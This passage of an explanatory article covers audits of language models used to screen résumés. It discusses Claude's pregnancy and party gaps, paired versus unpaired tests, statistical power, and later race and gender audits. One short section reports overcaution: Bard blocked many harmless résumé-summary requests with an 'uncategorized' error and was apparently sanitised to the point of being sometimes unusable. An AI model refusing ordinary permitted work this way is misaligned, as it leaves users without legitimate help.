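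Race and gender gaps remained small, and none of the 96 comparisons (two attributes in 24 categories for two models) was statistically significant. The largest gaps were Claude's race gaps of 7.1 points in agriculture and 6.9 in automobile jobs, which would matter to applicants if they were real. The samples may have been too small to reliably detect a gap of a few points.

Bard had no significant gap on any flag in the original three categories, but 13 of its 72 gaps on the flags were significant across all 24 categories, when chance alone should produce about four at most. Eight of the 13 concerned maternity leave, four concerned political affiliation and one concerned pregnancy. The maternity leave gap was 15.9 points in business process outsourcing and 13.5 among advocates, and the political affiliation gap was 15.9 points in clothing jobs and 15.0 in the arts. These gaps are still far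 smaller than Claude's, but an employer who read only the main results, which cover the original three categories, would have thought Bard almost even-handed.

### Claude-2 and Llama-2

The appendix also gives TPR gaps for three other models in the original three categories. Claude-2, the next version of Claude, had party gaps of only 6.5 to 8.2 points, compared with 33.9 to 47.1 in the first version. Its pregnancy gaps also fell, but were still 25.8 points for IT, 24.5 for teaching and 11.4 for construction. The maternity leave gap rose from 5.8 to 17.1 points for IT and from 6.4 to 13.5 for teaching, but fell from 15.2 to 6.0 for construction. The paper has no information on what Anthropic changed, so these results cannot show whether the company was trying to reduce any of these gaps.

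The two versions of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, had much smaller gaps. The larger version had no gaps above 2 points. The smaller version had significant gaps of 5 to 7 points on maternity leave for teaching and construction, and on political affiliation for construction. These results are hard to interpret because the paper reports only TPR gaps for the Llama-2 models, and a model that is useless for screening because it approves nearly every résumé would also have very small TPR gaps.

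### An employer's statement and a moved sentence

In one variation, the researchers added an equal-opportunity-employer statement to the prompt. In another, they kept the original prompt but moved the leave and pregnancy flags to different positions in the résumé. The table shows Claude's TPR gaps in percentage points.

| | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, original test | 27.9 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
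| Pregnancy, flag moved | 11.3 | 17.2 | 28.1 |
| Pregnancy, employer statement | 2.1 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Party, original test | 47.1 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| Party, employer statement | 48.3 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

The statement removed most of the pregnancy gap and none of the party gap. One possible reason is that American employers' statements usually list the characteristics protected by federal law, which include pregnancy but not political party. If this one did too, Claude may have applied it only to the listed characteristics. An employer who tested the statement only on pregnancy would have trusted it far too much.

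Even for pregnancy, the improvement was smaller than the true positive rates suggest. Claude still had significant true negative rate gaps of 6.5 to 19.4 points, and its selection rate gap for construction was still 14.2 points. For maternity leave, the statement reduced the selection rate gap for IT from 18.0 to 8.7 points, but the gap for construction grew from 20.1 to 31.6 points. Bard had little bias to remove, and its results barely changed.

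Moving the pregnancy flag reduced Claude's gap by 60% for IT, 44% for teaching and 37% for construction. Both tests gave the same information about the pregnancy, so at least part of the original gap depended on the flag's position. In the original prompt, the flag came at the end of the résumé and the résumé came at the end of the prompt, so the pregnancy was the last thing mentioned before the model answered.

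### Summaries

To save money, some employers might have a model summarise each résumé once and then check the summary against many jobs. The researchers therefore asked each model to summarise the flagged résumés, keeping the most important information for employment, and counted how often the flag appeared in the summary.

GPT-3.5 usually left out pregnancy and political affiliation, mentioning pregnancy in 2.5% to 6.3% of its summaries and political affiliation in 1.7% to 12.8%. It mentioned the leave more often, in 22.5% to 64.7%, perhaps because a two-year gap looks like part of a work history. Claude mentioned pregnancy in 80% to 94% of its summaries and political affiliation in 18% to 38%.

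Bard often blocked the content for an "uncategorized" reason and returned an error message instead of a summary. Depending on the flag, job and name, it summarised between 45% and 90% of the résumés. The researchers suggested that Google might have sanitised the model so heavily that it was sometimes unusable. The published figures cover only résumés with flags, so they do not show whether Bard would have blocked fewer résumés without flags.

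The same figures contain a racial difference that the paper does not discuss. Bard summarised 94 of the 120 IT résumés from pregnant women with Black-sounding names, but only 65 of the 120 from those with White-sounding names. Résumés with Black-sounding names had the higher summary rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons of this kind. Bard had almost no race gap when it answered yes or no, so the effect of a name could differ substantially between tasks. In real hiring, the effect on applicants would depend on what the employer did with the résumés that Bard did not summarise.

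The researchers then had each model classify its own summaries. Only one significant TPR gap remained, Claude's on pregnancy for teaching. GPT-3.5's summaries had left out most of the flags, which could by itself explain the improvement. Claude's summaries kept nearly all mentions of pregnancy, so this cannot explain its improvement. When the researchers looked only at summaries that still contained a flag, they again found little bias. They proposed that a summary helps a model focus on relevant information. Another possibility is that a summary works the pregnancy into a description of the candidate, so that it no longer stands out as the final sentence. This would fit the smaller gaps after the researchers moved the flag. The paper doesn't directly test either explanation.

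### Asking Alpaca for reasons

GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude gave only a yes or a no. To look for the reasons behind the answers, the researchers used Alpaca, a small model derived from Meta's LLaMA. They could run Alpaca themselves and see the probability of every possible next word. Alpaca could not process a full résumé, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise the baseline résumés and then added the flags to the summaries. Alpaca's true positive rates differed significantly by maternity leave, pregnancy and political affiliation.

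They then used contrastive input decoding, a method from Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*. Two prompts that differ in one detail may lead to the same most likely answer, which hides differences among the less likely ones. The method brings them out by favouring words that are more likely after one prompt than after the other. If x is the prompt with the detail and x′ the prompt without it, then for each word w

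Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x′)

new probability of w ∝ p(w | x) × exp(λ × Δ(w))

The ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. λ sets the strength of the contrast, and at zero the model writes as usual. Suppose "experience" has a probability of 0.3 after both prompts, while "pregnant" has 0.2 after the first and 0.001 after the second. The model would ordinarily choose "experience". With λ at 10, the weight of "experience" stays at 0.3, but that of "pregnant" rises to 0.2 × exp(1.99), or about 1.46, so the model writes "pregnant". It then adds the chosen word to both prompts and repeats the calculation for the next word.

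Yona and colleagues asked the model T5 to complete a sentence about an aspiring doctor who failed an interview. It normally wrote that the applicant "was too nervous", whether the sentence used "her" or "his". At a λ of 50, it wrote that the woman had worn the wrong outfit and that the man lacked the required skills and experience.

Veldanda and colleagues gave Alpaca a résumé summary with and without a flag, each time followed by the words "The resume is not suitable because". For pregnancy, the completions included "She is pregnant". In another completion, the reason was that mentioning maternity leave was irrelevant to the job and "could be seen as a liability". In a third, it was that membership in the Republican Party could be a conflict of interest for some employers. Such reasons appeared only some of the time, and the paper gives no count.

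These completions are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt states that the résumé is unsuitable and asks why, so even a model that would have approved the applicant has to supply a reason. The method also selects words that the flag made more likely, and a sentence about pregnancy makes the word "pregnant" more likely in almost any text. The results show that Alpaca can connect pregnancy with rejection, but not that this connection caused its "no" answers. They are even weaker evidence about Claude, a different and much larger model.

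Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the strength of an effect, which could have helped here. They raised λ until the completions for the two prompts differed in meaning by a set amount. The lower the λ required, the stronger the effect of the change. They also tested trivial changes, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding mostly irrelevant information, and found T5 quite sensitive to small changes in wording. An auditor could use this method to compare the effect of a pregnancy flag with that of an irrelevant sentence.

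### The missing neutral sentence

The tests of pregnancy and leave compare résumés with and without an added sentence. A model might react to what the sentence reveals about the applicant, or to the presence of an odd remark that has nothing to do with the job. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third version with an equally odd but harmless sentence, such as "Please note that I am currently left-handed". Suppose a model approved 90% of the résumés that fit the job when nothing was added, 75% with the harmless sentence and 50% with the pregnancy flag. Of the 40 percentage point drop, 15 would then come from having an odd sentence at all and 25 from the pregnancy.

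Later work shows that the concern is realistic, at least for small models. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 fictitious candidates and changed only the presentation, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs or polishing the prose. The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates at a time. Across six open models, these changes altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons. Adding redundant sentences around the same facts, the change most like a neutral flag, altered the outcome of 25.2% of comparisons in one model.

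Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found something similar in four models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job posting. They replaced names with ones associated with a different race or gender. As controls, they swapped names within the same group, introduced ten typing errors or removed line breaks. These harmless changes sometimes moved the rankings as much as the demographic ones did. Without such controls, an auditor could mistake a model's general instability for racial bias.

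Instability alone would not produce Claude's results, however. A model that changes its answers at random should turn about as many rejections into approvals as approvals into rejections, which leaves the TPR gap near zero. A model that already approves 93% of fitting résumés has more approvals to lose, but random changes would have to affect a very large share of its answers to produce a gap of 45 points. If pregnancy itself did not cause the gap, the oddness of the sentence would have to push Claude consistently toward rejection.

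Other results from the experiment suggest that this is probably not the whole explanation. The leave flag is longer than the pregnancy flag and also irrelevant to the applicant's skills, but with Claude it produced a gap of only 5.8 points for women in IT, compared with 27.9 for pregnancy. An employer's promise not to discriminate nearly closed the pregnancy gap, and there is no obvious reason for such a promise to make Claude more tolerant of odd sentences. But moving the flag shrank the gap, and GPT-3.5 responded to the same sentence by approving people for the wrong jobs, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. Claude probably did penalise pregnancy, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

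The leave flag has another problem, because two years away from work might matter to an employer whatever the reason. It would have been useful to test a sentence about two years of travel or study, and to compare mothers directly with fathers, whose flags differ only in the word for the leave. The researchers tested paternity leave, but compared men who had taken it with men who had not. NYU Tandon used "mom penalty" in its headline but reported pronounced effects for both maternity and paternity gaps, so the penalty may not have been specific to mothers.

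The party comparison avoids these problems because résumés in both groups include the same irrelevant sentence, with only the party's name changed. Claude's gaps of 34 to 47 points are therefore the clearest evidence in the experiment of a bias outside race and gender. They don't show whether Claude penalised Republicans or rewarded Democrats. Testing that would require a comparison with résumés that mention no party, or that mention volunteering for a non-political organisation.

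Other researchers have built such controls into their tests. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, asked GPT-4 to rank a graduate student's CV against a copy with four additional items related to disability, including a leadership award and a scholarship. GPT-4 showed a bias against the longer CV, even though it listed more achievements. The researchers also checked that extra awards unrelated to disability did not count against an applicant, which ruled out length as the cause. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used the same collection of 2,484 résumés to test whether models prefer applicants who trust AI. It kept the 566 résumés that had a suitable introductory paragraph and did not mention AI. A language model then rewrote each paragraph to express either trust in AI or scepticism about it,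 in the same professional tone. As with the two parties, every applicant made a statement, and only its content differed.

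## What a finding of no gap can show

Veldanda and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender. The models may have treated the groups equally, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. To tell which, a reader needs to know how large a gap the experiment could have detected and whether a gap could realistically have appeared in the task.

### Two tests for the same answers

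In the earlier example, a model approves 180 of 200 fitting résumés under a White-sounding name and 170 of the same 200 under a Black-sounding name. The TPR gap is 5 percentage points, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test.

Fisher's exact test, which Veldanda and colleagues used, treats the answers as coming from two unrelated groups of applicants. Suppose x₁ of n₁ applicants in one group and x₂ of n₂ in the other receive a yes. If group makes no difference, the probability that the yeses divide in exactly this way is

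P = C(n₁, x₁) × C(n₂, x₂) / C(n₁ + n₂, x₁ + x₂)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value adds up this probability for the observed division and for every division that is no more likely. In the example it is about 0.17, which is well above the usual limit of 0.05.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. The reasoning is simple: if the name has no effect, a discordant pair should favour either name with equal probability, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs in which only the White-sounding copy receives a yes and c pairs in which only the Black-sounding copy does, the version that Gao and colleagues used is

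χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. In the example, b is 14 and c is 4, so χ² is 81 / 18, or 4.5, and the p-value is about 0.03. The gap in the same 400 answers is therefore significant under one test but not the other.

McNemar's test is the right one here because the copies are not unrelated. A strong résumé usually gets a yes under both names, and a weak one usually gets a no under both. Fisher's test counts this variation between résumés as noise that could have produced the gap, although it affects both names equally and cannot have done so. We can see the difference in the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of résumés to another:

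unpaired: √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

paired: √([(b + c)/n − gap²] / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true positive rates. For the example, the unpaired formula gives 3.3 points and the paired formula gives 2.1. The paired formula's advantage depends on how often the model gives both copies the same answer. If its answers to the two copies were unrelated, the formulas would give nearly the same result.

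General-purpose fairness software may not use the pairing. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) points out that three widely used toolkits, AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, are designed for a single population of labelled cases. An auditor who reshapes paired data to fit them loses the statistical power that pairing provides.

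### What the 2023 experiment could have missed

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the smallest gap that reaches this level is about 2.8 standard errors. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at 5%, and 0.84, for 80% power.)

For information technology jobs, Veldanda and colleagues had 120 résumés that fit the job. Each had two versions with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, which made 240 copies per group. With a true positive rate near 90%, the unpaired standard error of the gap between groups is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 240), or 2.7 points, so the smallest gap the test would detect with 80% power is about 8 points. The other two job categories had slightly fewer résumés.

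For a paired test we also need the share of discordant pairs, which the 2023 paper does not report. Gao and colleagues later measured it for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a different screening task. The model accepted 91% of profiles, 5.8% of the pairs were discordant, and it favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. If D is the discordant share and g the gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 2.8² × D / g² = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.021² ≈ 1,030

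An unpaired test would need about 2,900 copies in each group to detect the same gap. The table applies these figures to several designs. All the numbers are approximate and are based on the assumption that the pairs are independent.

| Design | Smallest gap detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 2.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 240 copies per group, unpaired test | 7.7 points | 12% |
| 240 pairs, paired test | 4.4 points | 27% |
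| 1,000 pairs, paired test | 2.1 points | 79% |
| 4,968 pairs, paired test | 1.0 point | over 99% |

The 2023 null result could not exclude a gap as large as the one Gao and colleagues later found, or as large as those economists have found among human employers. If GPT-3.5 had a 2.1-point gap in 2023, the test for one job category had about one chance in eight of detecting it. A paired test would have been better but still inadequate. It would have had only about 14 discordant pairs (pairs with different outcomes), and a split of nine to five or ten to four is not unusual in 14 coin tosses.

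The results across all 24 job categories are another sign that the test was too strict. None of the 96 tests of race and gender was significant, though at the 5% level about five should have been by chance even if no gap existed. We would expect this from an unpaired test on paired copies. If 5.8% of the pairs were discordant, a gap would have to be about 3.5 times its true standard error to be significant under Fisher's test, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in 1,000.

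The full collection of 2,484 résumés was large enough to settle the question for Bard and Claude. It gives 4,968 pairs per model, enough to detect a gap of about one point. But the researchers tested each category separately and published the gaps without plus or minus signs, so readers cannot combine them. They also released their code and data, which may allow someone to do the calculation.

Gao and colleagues criticise the experiment on other grounds, writing that its résumés "differ across candidates in education, experience, and skills", which makes it hard to isolate the effect of race. But each résumé carried all four names, so every group had the same education, experience and skills. Differences between résumés therefore could not create a gap or hide one by favouring a group, though they would have been a serious flaw if White-sounding and Black-sounding names had been on separate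 sets of résumés. They only added noise, because the test ignored the pairing. The variety was also an advantage, since a result from 120 real careers is better evidence about screening than one from a few templates.

None of this weakens the findings on pregnancy and political affiliation, because Claude's gaps of 28 to 47 points were large enough to be significant even on an inefficient test.

### Showing that a gap is small

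A confidence interval is more informative than a result of "not significant" because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. In the worked example, it runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points with the paired formula and from −1.5 to 11.5 points with the unpaired one.

Claude's race gap for information technology jobs in 2023 was 1.3 points. With a true positive rate of about 93%, the unpaired interval runs from roughly 3 points in one direction to 6 in the other. The paper's phrase "no detectable bias" is accurate, but shortening it to "no bias" would rule out gaps that the data allow.

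To support the stronger claim, an auditor can run an equivalence test. This test assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin, whereas an ordinary test assumes there is no gap. The auditor then has to produce evidence that the gap is smaller than the margin. In the most common version, the auditor chooses the margin before seeing the data and concludes that the groups are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. A small experiment has a wide interval and fails the equivalence test, whereas in an ordinary test a small experiment makes a finding of "no gap" more likely.

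If there is truly no gap and 5.8% of pairs are discordant, an auditor needs about 1,240 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points, and about 5,000 pairs to show that it is under 1 point. Audits of this size are feasible with a language model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's interval for the race gap was −0.48 to +0.21 points, which would pass a test with a margin of half a point.

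Choosing the margin is difficult. Veldanda and colleagues highlighted gaps above 15% of the higher group's rate, and their race and gender results in the three main categories are well below that. Claude's result for information technology would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 6 points but fail one with a margin of 2. The largest field experiment on American employers found a 2.1-point gap against Black applicants, so a test with a margin much above 2 would count that discrimination as equal treatment.

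### Repeated use of the same résumé

The calculations above treat each pair as a separate piece of evidence. In practice several pairs often come from one résumé or one job posting, and their results tend to resemble one another. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With m pairs per cluster and a correlation ρ between their results, n pairs are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In the 2023 experiment, each résumé supplied one female and one male pair for the test of race. If the correlation between them was 0.5, the 240 pairs were worth 160.

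Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each of 6,006 postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and calculated the gap using all the pairs from those postings. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the interval is 1.82 to 2.43 points. The simple paired formula gives 1.82 to 2.42, so clustering by posting made almost no difference for this model.

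*Can AI Judge You?* reports 16,800 evaluations, but these came from four models reading 210 résumés 20 times each, and the 210 résumés were variations on 14 originals. Repeated readings show how stable a model's answer is, but not how it would treat a different résumé. If all 20 readings of each résumé agreed, an analyst who counted them as independent would get a confidence interval about 4.5 times too narrow.

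### Many comparisons

Audits usually test several models, jobs and attributes. The 2023 experiment's main results involve 45 comparisons (three models, three job categories and five attributes). If there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^m, or 90% for 45 tests. Choosing the comparisons in advance, as Veldanda and colleagues did, does not remove this problem.

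The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 models, that level falls from 0.05 to 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found are not significant by this standard, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. An auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m. The k smallest p-values count as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to at most 5%, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use this correction in an automated audit that calculates nine measures for each of ten versions of a résumé, or 90 results.

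Both corrections reduce false alarms but make real gaps easier to miss. That is reasonable when a researcher claims to have found bias. But a developer who wants to report no bias has an incentive to add tests, because correcting for all of them makes every gap harder to detect. Readers can see this in the confidence intervals for the gaps, which widen if the auditor corrects them too.

### Easy cases and yes-or-no answers

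Even a very large experiment can find no gap if the task leaves the name little chance to affect the answer. Suppose a model approves an applicant when an internal score passes a cutoff, the scores follow a bell curve, and a Black-sounding name lowers the score by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the cutoff lets half of the applicants through, the gap in approval rates is 4.0 percentage points. The gap falls to 1.9 points if the cutoff lets 90% through and 0.3 points at 99%, because fewer applicants score close enough to the cutoff for the penalty to change the answer.

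The 2023 task was easy because a résumé only had to match an occupation, so the measured gaps could be smaller than those in a competitive search. Auditors can address this by including borderline résumés and reporting the acceptance rate beside every gap.

They can also ask for scores, which preserve differences that a yes-or-no answer loses. *Can AI Judge You?* removed required qualifications from résumés, or added preferred ones, and tested whether each model weighted the qualifications differently. For required qualifications, scores from 0 to 100 revealed such differences in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, while yes-or-no answers revealed them in only 15. For preferred qualifications, the figures were 27 and 1. If yes-or-no answers miss so many differences between qualifications, they could easily miss the smaller effect of a name.

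But a gap in scores need not become a gap in decisions. For Nemotron-3-Ultra, the best cutoff score reproduced the model's own yes-or-no answers with a balanced accuracy of 98.7% (the average of the rates for yeses and for noes). For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, the best cutoff reached only about 80%, so these models' scores and decisions partly reflect different judgements. An auditor should therefore test the type of answer the employer will use, and add scores as a more sensitive check.

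The same researchers tested each résumé under 80 Indian names, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. They found no significant association between the type of surname and the scores or decisions. But the same résumé could receive very different scores under different names. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is associated with the protected groups, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave another résumé 78 under a surname associated with those groups and 55 under one that is not. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the examples are not evidence of caste bias, and scores might differ as much between two surnames from outside the protected groups. The examples do show that the average gap between groups can be near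 zero even when a name greatly affects particular applicants' scores.

### Order, prompt format and harmless edits

Some employers ask a model to choose between résumés, and the order of the résumés can affect its choice more than their content. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. When the researchers presented four résumés in all 24 orders, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last.

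Randomising the order of the résumés keeps a model's preference for one position from looking like a racial gap, but it can also make a model that evaluates no one look fair. A model that always picked the second résumé would choose each group about half the time. It is better to present every pair in both orders and report how often the model picks the same candidate.

The format of the prompt can have a similar effect. Chen and Xiao tested three small chat models with and without the markers that normally separate the user's message from the model's reply. They measured validity, the share of comparisons in which the better qualified of two candidates received the higher score. With the markers, validity rose from 0.62 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.55 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.29 to 0.58 for Gemma-2-2B. Since a tie counts as a failure, a validity below 0.5 probably means that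 the model gave many candidates equal scores. Such a model will also give equal scores to Emily and Lakisha, which an auditor who used the wrong format could mistake for fairness.

Changes in wording seem to matter less for larger models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested three versions of its instructions on nine models and got similar results with each version.

Harmless edits to the résumé itself are a bigger problem, at least for small models, as the earlier results from Chen and Xiao showed. They analyzed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in more detail. Simulating the errors that software makes when it extracts text from a file changed the outcome of 47% of the comparisons between candidates, more than any other edit. Polishing the prose changed 40%. Two simple programs that only match keywords changed 4% to 5% of their decisions, but Chen and Xiao warn against preferring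 them, because the edits kept most of the keywords and the programs identified the better candidate less than half the time.

A pure name test avoids most of this instability because only the name changes. Audits that reword the second copy so that the two résumés don't look identical reintroduce the instability. The rewording produces discordant pairs in both directions, which doesn't change the average gap but makes it harder to detect. If 30% of pairs were discordant instead of 5.8%, an auditor would need about 5,300 pairs to detect a 2.1-point gap, five times as many.

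### Whether the model can judge résumés at all

A model that approved applicants at random would have no gap on any attribute. A finding of no gap therefore shows little without evidence that the model responds to qualifications. The 2023 experiment provides this evidence for Bard, which classified 94% of the résumés correctly.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* examines this. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three of these, and stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications. Each model then compared two résumés and could choose one or abstain.

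When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models chose the better one at least 95% of the time. When they differed by one, accuracy was much lower. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of comparisons, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 50% to 59% and Llama-3.3-70B in 44% to 50%. Most errors were abstentions, so when the models erred, they usually failed to detect the difference rather than choosing the weaker candidate. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

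These numbers are probably too favorable, because the share of correct choices was 9 points lower on average on real résumés from an internet forum. The models tested were current in 2025. Newer ones may do better, but they need the same check.

The researchers also had models compare equally qualified candidates who differed in race or gender, where the correct response is to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of comparisons and Llama-3.1-8B in 18%. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, some models chose certain groups more often than others. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which had abstained in 95% of the software engineering comparisons. GPT-5's choices were close to even.

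Giving a model the option to abstain can hide a preference. That preference affects few applicants if a recruiter reviews the resulting ties, but it may decide who is interviewed if the software has to break every tie to produce a ranking.

### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real screening decisions, shows how pooling can hide a gap. It analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all assessed between 2018 and 2022 by software from the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a statistical model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. These were not language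 models and did not read résumés, so the study is relevant here for its method of analysis, but its findings cannot be used to estimate how large a language model's gaps are.

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no difference large enough to cause concern under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The software recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

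They then analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. Real applicants are different people, so an unpaired test is correct here. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, and an overall rate p for the two groups together, the test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

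and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had an adverse impact on them, or 10.6% after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These positions were popular, and received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had an adverse impact after the correction, and they received 15% of that group's applications. If these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

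Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, illustrates the contrast with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group has as many warehouse applicants as finance applicants, both groups have a pooled rate of 50%, even though the Black rate in finance is only 0.6 times the White rate. In the real data, only 17 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on White applicants even before the correction, so this kind of cancelling probably mattered less than dilution. Large gaps at a minority of positions seem to have been averaged with small gaps at many others.

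Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. This matters in New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring software. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race. Nobody recorded which applicants suited the job, so the results measure gaps in selection rates, not in true positive rates. The researchers also had no human decisions on the same applicants for comparison.

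Splitting the data reduces the power of each test, which weakened the 2023 experiment when it tested job categories one at a time. Pooling restores the power but can hide gaps that differ between jobs. An auditor can do both by reporting the pooled gap with its confidence interval and then testing whether the gaps vary between jobs more than chance would produce. This is practical with language models because an auditor can create as many pairs for each job as the calculation requires.

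Small gaps also matter more when many employers use one vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from pymetrics, a higher share than would be expected if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where 108 companies made their own decisions. An applicant undervalued by one employer can apply to another, but that helps less if both use similar software.

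## Race and gender gaps found in later audits

Since 2023, researchers have run audits large enough to detect gaps of one or two percentage points. Most models released since 2024 have treated race and gender groups about equally, or slightly favoured women and Black applicants, in yes-or-no decisions and scores. Models have favoured men in salary estimates. Most of these audits report gaps in callbacks, scores or salaries but not TPR gaps, usually because nobody had labelled which applicants fit the job.

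### Callback decisions

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs of profiles, which differed only in the name. For gender, they compared male and female names within each race, which gave 48,048 pairs, and published results for 13 of the models. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap that is significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests.

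| Model | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs in the race test | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | 5.8% | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | 3.8% | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | 15.2% | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | 4.1% | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37* | 8.1% | −0.03 |
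| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | 9.2% | −2.12* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40* | 6.9% | not published |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | 5.6% | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | 2.3% | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | 5.9% | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. No later model significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and 10 of the 12 with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80.

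These gaps are in callbacks across all profiles, including those of applicants who didn't suit the job, so the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) could be larger or smaller.

In OpenAI's models, the race gap went from +2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and a non-significant −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026). The gender gap changed similarly, from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11. Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected the old bias and then moved toward neutrality as their methods matured. Results from other companies' models give less support to a later move toward neutrality. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

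GPT-3.5-turbo's preference was probably stronger than its gap of 2.12 points would indicate, because it approved 91% of the profiles and so had few borderline cases. If its internal scores followed a bell curve, that gap would correspond to a penalty of about 0.13 standard deviations for a Black-sounding name. Under the same assumption, Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.01 points, at an approval rate of 42%, would correspond to a bonus of only 0.08 standard deviations.

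Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and they suggest that a single change in post-training caused both. The correlation calculated from the published gaps is weak, at about 0.3 across the 13 models and close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women but no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and a gender gap of less than one point.

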